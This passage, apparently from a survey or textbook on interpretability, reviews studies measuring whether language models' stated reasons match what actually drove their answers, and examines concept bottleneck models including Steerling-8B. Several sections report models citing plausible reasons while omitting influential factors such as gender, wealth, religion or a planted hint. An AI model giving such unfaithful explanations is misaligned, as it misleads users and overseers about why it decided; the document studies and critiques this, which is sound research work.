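Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested three models on LIBERTy's disease posts, on film reviews, and on choosing the better of two answers to a question from Reddit. No true graph exists to compare the results with, so they checked whether the concepts with arrows to a model's prediction were good at predicting it. Predictions from these concepts were 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the average for other sets of concepts. This is weak evidence for the arrows, because a concept can predict an output well without influencing it. They tested only direct arrows, not longer chains of influence.

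For the disease posts, all three models proposed nearly the same concepts, which matched symptoms in LIBERTy's equations. For film reviews, the concepts differed. Gemini 2 Flash proposed "sincerity" and "focus", while Qwen3-14B proposed "audience appeal" and "performance quality". The researchers conclude that the models reason differently, but they ran the search only once per model, and the results may depend on which reviews the model saw together. All three models also proposed "enjoyment", which is almost another word for a positive review, so it explains little about how the model recognised one.

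The Reddit task is the closest to question answering. The qualities that make an answer good vary so much between questions that the researchers built a separate graph for each question. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the model's choice in more than 30% of cases, so they ran every chain in both orders.

The same model proposes the concepts, rewrites the texts and judges whether the rewrites succeeded, so its mistakes can pass unnoticed from one step to the next. People could check a sample of the rewrites. They could also test an arrow from a concept to the prediction by having a different model change only that concept in new texts, then measuring whether the prediction changes.

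## Checking a model's stated reasons for its answer

A language model can also explain its answer in words, usually by referring to concepts such as a job candidate's experience or a patient's blood pressure. These explanations are easy to get and read, but they can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Rewriting the question can reveal this. For example, if swapping two candidates' genders changes the answer, an explanation that never mentions gender has left out an important influence on the answer.

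Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reason a model states can differ from the actual reason for its answer. They took ambiguous questions from BBQ, a dataset about social stereotypes, and added weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing or saying. Language models sometimes gave biased answers and cited the weak evidence as the reason.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations gave gender as a reason. Many cited age, but not consistently. One credited the younger woman with more energy, and another credited the older woman with more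 experience.

### A score for stated reasons

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called causal concept faithfulness. For each concept in a question, they estimate how much it affects the model's answer and how often the model's explanations mention it, then calculate how well the two estimates agree.

A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question and rewrites the question with one concept changed. It either replaces the information, for example by swapping two people's genders, or removes it. The model under test then answers each version 50 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer.

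Here the causal concept effect measures how far the answer probabilities move between the original question *x* and its counterfactual versions *x*′, in which concept *C* has a different value. If *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, the effect is

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over all *x*′ of Σ *P*(*y* | *x*′) ln [*P*(*y* | *x*′) / *P*(*y* | *x*)]

where the sum covers all possible answers. This sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the answers stay the same and grows as they change. For the nurse question, swapping the genders gives 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42. Unlike the effects in the previous section, it doesn't indicate which answer gained.

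The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer:

EE(*x*, *C*) = average over *x* and all *x*′ of *P*(the explanation cites *C*)

GPT-4o reads the explanations and makes this judgement. Merely repeating a detail from the question doesn't count. To save money, Matton and colleagues used only the explanations for the original question. For gender in the nurse example, the result is 0.

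The faithfulness score of a question is the Pearson correlation between these two quantities across its concepts:

*F*(*x*) = corr(CE(*x*, *C*), EE(*x*, *C*))

The score for a question is high if the explanations cite the influential concepts more often than the others. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

### Making do with few answers

Fifty answers per version are too few to calculate these effects directly. If a model never chooses option B before an edit and chooses it once afterwards, the estimated *P*(B | *x*) is 0 and the divergence is infinite. Even an irrelevant edit will usually produce a small positive effect, because the answers vary by chance.

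Matton and colleagues estimate all the effects in a dataset together, using a hierarchical model. A regression estimates how much each edit changes the log-odds of each answer. They assume that concepts of the same category, such as "identity", have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If identity has large effects in most questions, the hierarchical model will estimate a large effect in another question from less evidence.

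The correlations have the same problem, because a question may contain only three concepts. Matton and colleagues rescale both quantities within each question so that the slope of a fitted line equals the correlation. They then estimate the slopes for different questions together, assuming that they are similar. This makes the results more stable, but each question's score depends partly on the other questions.

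### Thirty questions about social bias

Matton and colleagues used 30 of Turpin's BBQ questions in their first experiment and 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, in their second. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals, which contain the true score with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
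| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both datasets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The method does give high scores where one would expect them. In five of the BBQ questions, the passage more or less states the answer, for example by mentioning who stayed in the car, and all three models scored 0.95 on these.

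The two GPT models' explanations nearly always cited what people were doing, whether or not it had affected the answer, and nearly always left out the people's social identity. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is "generally incompetent" and can answer "undetermined".

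| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude: effect | Claude: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the situation. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The situation was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the "undetermined" answers. Matton and colleagues plausibly attribute this to safety training, but they didn't test that explanation.

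Swapping the men's wealth showed that GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was rich. This is a bias, though not the usual stereotype, and the model's explanations almost never mentioned wealth. GPT-3.5 still has the highest score for this question because its explanations correctly cited what the men were doing. Matton and colleagues point out that leaving a social bias out of an explanation may be more harmful than leaving out the effect of a safety measure, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

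### Thirty medical questions

For MedQA, the researchers only removed concepts, because they couldn't easily judge whether a changed test result was medically plausible. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She is anorexic, insists that she is fat and refuses food, but is "alert and oriented". The question asks for the best long-term treatment. These are Claude's results for five of the nine concepts:

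| Concept | Effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Belief that she is fat | 0.07 | 100% |
| Eating disorder | 0.04 | 100% |

Removing the words about her mental status changed Claude's usual answer from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric treatment. The change is medically reasonable, since an alert patient may be less likely to need hospital care. But a doctor who read only the explanations would think the vital signs mattered and her mental status did not.

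The eating disorder's small measured effect is harder to believe. Matton and colleagues suspect that Claude could still infer anorexia from the other details after they removed the word. If so, Claude was right to cite the eating disorder in its explanations, and the score of −0.27 for this question is too low. The omission of mental status from the explanations is better evidence against them, because mental status had a large measured effect.

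### Problems with the method

The method assumes that each concept can change while the others stay the same. Matton and colleagues checked the concept lists for 15 questions from each dataset and found overlapping concepts in two from each. In one medical question, for example, "symptoms" and "reason for the visit" referred to the same information. More generally, if a passage contains two facts that are each enough to determine the answer, removing either one alone has no effect, so an explanation that cites both would look unfaithful. Removing related concepts together would address this, but Matton and colleagues leave that for future work.

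The rewriting model also makes mistakes. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each dataset and found errors in 6% of those from BBQ and 10% of those from MedQA. In a question about who was trying to buy drugs, GPT-4o was supposed to change the people's races but changed their genders too. The researchers relabelled the concept as "social identities", so the result is still valid, but it no longer isolates the effect of race.

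Toker and colleagues found that such edits miss knock-on effects, but that matters less here because Matton and colleagues are interested only in direct effects. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o was also one of the tested models and judged every explanation.

A correlation over three concepts can also mislead. In the bake sale question, all of Claude's effects round to 0.03, so nothing in the passage made much difference to its answer. Claude still scored 0.45 because the method rescales the effects, which magnifies differences of less than 0.01. The interval, from −0.18 to 1.00, rightly suggests that this score means little.

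The correlation also depends on the number of concepts, so scores aren't directly comparable between questions with different numbers of concepts. If only one of *n* concepts affects the answer and the explanations always cite a different one, the correlation is −1/(*n* − 1). This is −0.5 for three concepts but about −0.13 for nine, even though the explanations are equally wrong in both cases.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, found a related problem in tests that insert a word into a text and check whether the explanation mentions it. The correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it depends on how many of the inserted words changed the answer. Suppose the explanations mention 80% of the words that changed the answer and 20% of those that didn't. The correlation is 0.60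 if half of the inserted words changed the answer but 0.31 if only one in twenty did, although the explanations are just as good. Longer explanations also affect the score because they mention more words of both kinds. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose comparing the two percentages directly, using both brief and detailed explanations. Across 75 models, larger ones were consistently more faithful, the opposite of the pattern that Matton and colleagues saw in three models.

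### Tests on newer models

The three models that Matton and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies have run similar tests on newer models, including some that reason at length before answering.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for influential concepts that models leave out of their reasoning. They tested seven models on decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. As in the earlier method, a language model proposes the concepts and writes two versions of each application. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision differs. They treat a concept as influential only if significantly more of the differing decisions favour one version, since random changes should favour each about equally often. They treat it as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of these pairs.

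Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In its reasoning for one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Across the three tasks, the unmentioned gender biases favoured women and the unmentioned racial biases favoured minorities. Most effects were between 2 and 6 points.

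Training a model to reason at length didn't reduce unmentioned biases on the loan task, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many as an ordinary model of the same size and family. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to have particular biases. The method detected 85% of those the model was told to hide and correctly excluded all of those it was told to state. A model judged whether edits changed anything besides the intended concept, and this check removed 42% of the proposed concepts, which shows how hard it is to change one thing at a time.

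In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. When they blanked out the part of the question that a reasoning step relied on, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so the other 90% of steps may still have mattered.

They also added a hint that named a wrong option, and the models chose that option 74–85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. Turpin and colleagues had found similar results in much older models.

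In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a similar study of 150 MedQA questions and six models, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) report that removing a concept cited in the explanation changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The answer changed 21% of the time when it was originally correct and 40% when it was wrong, which they call a "correctness paradox". A simpler explanation may be that their measure counts every change of answer, so a model that switches between options anyway will seem to depend on whatever they removed. Consistent with this, the score was higher on questions where the model's answers varied more. In their worked example, "DiGeorge syndrome" counts as a cause of the answer, although it is the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in their summary of the case.

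Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that changing one concept at a time can't reveal how concepts work in combination. They also found that applying Matton's method to cancer patients produced medically inconsistent cases. Instead, they pair real records that differ in at most two features and test whether a model's explanation of its answer on one record helps another model predict its answer on the other. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictions were right 74.0% of the time without the explanation and 81.4% with it, so the explanations removed 28% of the errors (7.4 / 26.0). Across the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. More reasoning effort made little difference.

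These explanations evidently contain useful information, but less of it may come from self-knowledge than the paper's title suggests. Most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the Claude 4.5 models' explanations with ones that other companies' models had written for the same answer, the reduction in errors fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

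Similar tests exist for images and activations. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits what an explanation mentions in a picture, sometimes changing two things in succession. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds concepts that are active both when a model reasons in writing and when it answers directly, removes them from the activations and measures how much the answer's probability falls. Tests on activations examine the process inside the model more directly. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that Matton's method compares only concepts and outputs, so it can show that an explanation omits gender but not how the model came to omit it.

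### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer can judge most studies of this kind by asking a few questions:

- How often does the answer change if nobody edits the question? An effect should be clearly larger than this.
- Did a person check the edits, especially those behind the most striking examples?
- Did the researchers also remove related concepts together? If not, a small effect is weak evidence that a stated reason was false.
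- Does the study report each concept's effect and how often explanations cite it? A single score can conceal an omission that matters, such as race or gender.
- Do the intervals support the ranking of the models, and do the questions have similar numbers of concepts?
- What counts as citing a concept? Reasoning that calls an applicant's religion "irrelevant" mentions it without giving it as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as citing the concept, while Matton and colleagues do not.
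- Did the same model write the edits, judge the explanations and take the test?
- Which text did the researchers test? The reasoning that a model writes before answering may differ from the explanation that users see.

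## Building models that answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model's predictions have to pass through named concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced this design for image classifiers in 2020. By contrast, ordinary training does not tie a language model's stated reasons, or the probes and CAVs that researchers fit to a finished model, to the computation behind the model's answers.

### From input to concepts to output

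The first part of the model turns an input *x* into concept scores *c*, and the second part predicts the output *y* from those scores alone:

*x* → *c* → *y*

Training requires concept labels for each example as well as the correct output. One loss penalises wrong concept scores and another penalises wrong predictions. The second part is usually linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum. For a model that predicts a restaurant review's star rating, starting from a baseline of 3, it might look like this:

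| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Good service | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Varied menu | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The prediction is 3.6 stars. Suppose a user notices that the review includes "The waiter was never too busy to chat", which the model misclassified as a complaint. Changing the service score from −1 to +1 raises the prediction to 4.8. This corrects one prediction but doesn't change the part of the model that made the mistake. That part is still an ordinary neural network, so the table explains the rating but not why the model gave service a score of −1.

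The design can also reduce accuracy. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, point out that the concept scores can't contain more information about the output than the input does, and often contain less. Two reviews with the same three scores get the same rating, even if one also mentions food poisoning. Many later models therefore add a residual, a channel that carries information missing from the concept scores. This improves accuracy, but the prediction no longer depends only on the concepts.

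### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose scores can take any value from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as good service. A model trained to predict ratings might learn to score good service at 0.9 when the food is also good and at 0.6 when it isn't. Both scores correctly indicate good service, but the difference between them helps predict the rating. The explanation then overstates the effect of service, because part of that effect is due to the food.

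Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a company report on a model discussed below, gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. The score's contribution to the output would still be calculated correctly, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem. Koh and colleagues reduced leakage by training the two parts separately and giving the second the true concept labels, so that it could not learn to use hidden information in the scores.

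A concept can also just restate the answer. If a model predicts a restaurant's rating from the concept "would recommend", the explanation is accurate but not very informative.

### Letting a language model choose the concepts

Few text datasets have concept labels, so *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to propose concepts and score texts on them. Its Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts and looks for texts that it predicts badly. With only "food quality" and "atmosphere", it can't distinguish a three-star review that praises both but complains about the limited menu from a five-star review that praises everything. Given such examples, the language model might propose "menu variety". The method keeps a new concept only if it improves predictions on a sample of 100 training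 texts, and it stops after 30 attempts.

Each concept comes with a question, a list of possible answers and a guide to choosing between them. To score a new text, the language model answers the question and quotes the relevant words. Positive answers count as +1, negative ones as −1 and all others as 0, and a linear layer makes the prediction from these scores. A score with only three possible values can carry less hidden information than a continuous one. A review's overall tone could still influence how the language model scores the service.

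On 12 datasets, this method performed about as well as GPT-4 prompted with a few examples and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. It did best on sentiment and was weaker on news and science. Ludan and colleagues found that most of the concepts were good, though some were redundant or leaked the answer. In their restaurant example, one of the two most important concepts was "customer recommendation", which is close to the star rating itself.

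Using a language model to score every text on every concept would take about 267 million queries for a dataset of 560,000 texts and 476 concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoid these queries by comparing sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. They ask ChatGPT for a list of concepts once per class, then score each text by how similar its embedding is to each concept's embedding. They train a language model with a bottleneck layer to reproduce these scores, then train a linear layer to predict the class from a small number of concepts.

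Before training the bottleneck, they also correct the scores. If a concept came from the list for one class and the text belongs to another, its score becomes zero. The table compares accuracy with and without this step with that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Bottleneck, uncorrected | Bottleneck, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
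| AG News | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction uses the correct class and accounts for nearly all of the recovered accuracy. For example, a favourable film review might say the plot is weak. If "weak plot" came from the list for negative reviews, the correction sets its score for this text to zero, even though the concept is present. The bottleneck therefore learns something closer to "weak plot in a negative review", which is a likely source of leakage. To check this, one could test whether the "weak plot" score rises for favourable reviews that criticise the plot.

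Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues report that people rated their model's explanations 1.5 times as highly as those of earlier methods. The raters judged whether texts matched a concept's name and which explanation seemed better. These tasks measure plausibility, although the researchers call them a test of faithfulness.

They also built a version that generates text, including a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets users steer its replies. They report that it performs as well as ordinary models.

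### Bottlenecks at several layers

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) proposed reading concepts from several layers of a language model instead of only the last one. A small module at each chosen layer turns the token activations into a few concept scores, and a learned gate filters them. The final prediction uses only summaries of these scores. The layers still pass their full activations to one another, so the bottleneck applies only to the final prediction.

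Training uses no concept labels. After training, a language model names each concept from the phrases that activate it most, so the names are as uncertain as those of any discovered concept.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the predictions rely on the concepts by removing the concepts that most supported a prediction and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number at random. Some difference is almost inevitable, because the concepts are the prediction's only input. The test shows that particular concepts matter to a prediction, but not that their names are right.

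On toxic comments, the model's accuracy was close to that of an ordinary ModernBERT. On a dataset with many overlapping emotions it was less accurate than RoBERTa, especially for rare emotions, though a variant that started from a model already trained on the task closed much of the gap. The task most like writing an answer was choosing a missing verb from the whole vocabulary, and there a version without concepts ranked the options better.

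### How Steerling-8B splits its activations

Steerling-8B applies a bottleneck to a general language model with 8 billion parameters. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and described it in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first inherently interpretable language model. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in masked tokens several at a time rather than writing strictly from left to right.

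Guide Labs obtained concept labels by extracting tags from millions of documents, merging them into 33,732 concepts and having a language model name them. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages. In a small blind study of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words most associated with each concept. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people scored 3.50. The study supports the automatic names, but it doesn't test what the trained model represents under those names.

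The labels apply to whole passages. If *k*ₜ is a concept's activation at token *t*, the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage is

1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ)

If a concept's activations at two tokens are 0.5 and 0.6, the probability that the passage contains the concept is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Training compares this probability with the label, so the model can match a positive label by activating the concept at any token in the passage.

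Just before the output layer, the model splits each token's activation vector *h* into three parts:

*h* = Σ *kᵢKᵢ* + Σ *uⱼUⱼ* + *ε*

The first sum covers the roughly 33,000 supervised concepts, where *kᵢ* is a concept's activation and *Kᵢ* its learned direction. The second covers about 101,000 unsupervised concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual *ε* is whatever the two sums leave out. According to Guide Labs, later training limited each token to 32 supervised and 128 unsupervised concepts.

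The output layer is linear, so the logit of a token *y* splits in the same way. If *W* is the output layer's weight vector for that token, a supervised concept contributes *kᵢ*(*Kᵢ* · *W*). Suppose *h* is (1, 1) and *W* is (2, 1), which gives a logit of 3:

| Part | Activation | Direction | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised concept, "risk" | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
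| Unsupervised concept | 0.5 | (0.2, 1) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| Residual | | | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 |

The contributions always add up to the logit, because the residual is defined as the remainder. They would add up even if the concepts had meaningless names or contributed almost nothing, so the exactness that Guide Labs emphasises is not evidence that the named concepts matter.

Guide Labs explains a longer piece of an answer by adding up each concept's contributions over the tokens in that piece. In one example, the model answers the question "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" by saying that this is not an easy choice, then discussing risk and diversification. The top concepts are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". Most of these describe the subject or style of the reply, and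 a reply that recommended the single stock might have had a similar list. Guide Labs acknowledges that its concepts mostly describe the content of texts.

### What Guide Labs reports about performance

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with older open models of similar size, using their published scores:

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
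| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The company describes its model as within about 10% of these models on average, although the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That is a fair summary of the averages, but its model trails the best one by almost 16 points. The comparison also can't show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance, because the models differ in their data and design. To measure this effect, Guide Labs trained pairs of much smaller models with and without concepts. It reports that the concepts reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

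### How much the named concepts contribute

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the logits, measured by absolute size and counting supervised and unsupervised concepts together. In the example above, the same calculation gives (2.0 + 0.7) / 3.0, or 90%. The result would still be 90% if "risk" contributed 0.1 and the unsupervised concept 2.6, but almost none of the explanation would then come from a named concept.

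*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the design earlier, without a residual. Guide Labs later included one because small models trained without it were noticeably less capable. According to the release announcement, removing the residual from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be true, since a residual may help a model learn even if removing it after training makes little difference.

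Barbiero and colleagues measured the role of the supervised concepts independently. They calculated how the model's final activations respond to small changes in the input, and how much of this response the most active concepts account for. Their measure is 0 if the concepts account for all of the response and 1 if they account for none. With about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the supervised ones, the measure fell below 0.1.

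They conclude that human-supervised concepts substantially determine the predictions. But they left the unsupervised concepts out of the calculation, so the result can't show what share of a prediction the supervised ones account for. It shows that relatively few supervised concepts account for most of the supervised concepts' combined contribution. Even 500 concepts are far more than anyone can read. Guide Labs describes a smaller number, 32 per token, possibly because the two counts cover different things. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only the 16 most active concepts, the model's predictions got worse.

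They also trained small language models on children's stories, with 623 concepts. A pure bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap. Changing a concept had a weaker average effect on the next token in a model built like Steerling than in the other three designs they compared. However, they changed concepts in this model by adding directions at early layers, and in the others by setting the concept scores directly. In a second test, suppressing a group of concepts in the Steerling-like model almost eliminated the associated words.

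Their own design trains the concept part as if the residual did not exist, then trains the residual to supply what the concepts miss. Switching off the residual therefore shows what the concepts predict alone. This design had the lowest perplexity of the four.

### Whether the labels drive the output

An undated forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection, that training activations to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The writer invites corrections. The objection needs correcting because in Steerling-8B the activations feed directly into the output, so changing one changes the logit by a known amount.

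It is harder to dismiss a narrower version of the objection, that a supervised concept may affect the output through information its label doesn't mention. To limit such leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept activations with the true labels during training. It phased this out in the final stage so that the model would learn to work without labels. From then on, training again rewarded any hidden information that improved predictions.

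Steering tests don't resolve this. In these tests, Guide Labs adds a concept's direction to the model's activations to bring the concept into the text. After the main training, some less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. The researchers then trained the model specifically to activate an added concept and produce words typical of it. The combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Simply describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version. Steering now works better partly because the model was trained to respond to it, so the improvement is weak evidence about which concepts drive the model's ordinary answers.

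### Using a bottleneck for question answering

The classification models above suit questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a review is favourable. They don't transfer easily to questions whose options change every time, because their final layer learns one set of weights per class. Steerling-8B can answer both kinds of question. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced an invitation-only platform that runs a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions.

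A linear output layer lets us calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to the gap between two answers. If *W*ᴀ and *W*ʙ are the weight vectors for the tokens "No" and "Yes", a concept contributes *kᵢKᵢ* · (*W*ᴀ − *W*ʙ) to the preference for "No". With *W*ᴀ = (2, 1) and *W*ʙ = (1.5, 1), the concept "risk" adds 2.0 to the "No" logit and 1.6 to the "Yes" logit, so it contributes only 0.4 to the preference. Looking only at its contribution to "No" would greatly exaggerate its role. For a longer answer, the calculation is exact only for each token given the text around it, because a different early token can change the rest of the answer.

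Evaluations of these models don't show that the models explain their answers faithfully. Guide Labs' four measures of interpretability cover how well the model detects concepts, how separate the supervised and unsupervised concepts are, how much both contribute, and whether a concept's direction favours words that fit its name. None tests whether the concepts listed for an answer predict how that answer changes when someone rewrites the question.

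One could easily run such a test on the savings question by replacing "one stock" with "a savings account", keeping the rest of the wording, and measuring how far the preference for "No" falls. If it falls by 2.0 and "risk" and other relevant supervised concepts account for 1.8 of that, the explanation is good. If they account for only 0.2 and the rest comes from unsupervised concepts and the residual, the named concepts describe the answer's topic but leave out most of what decided it.
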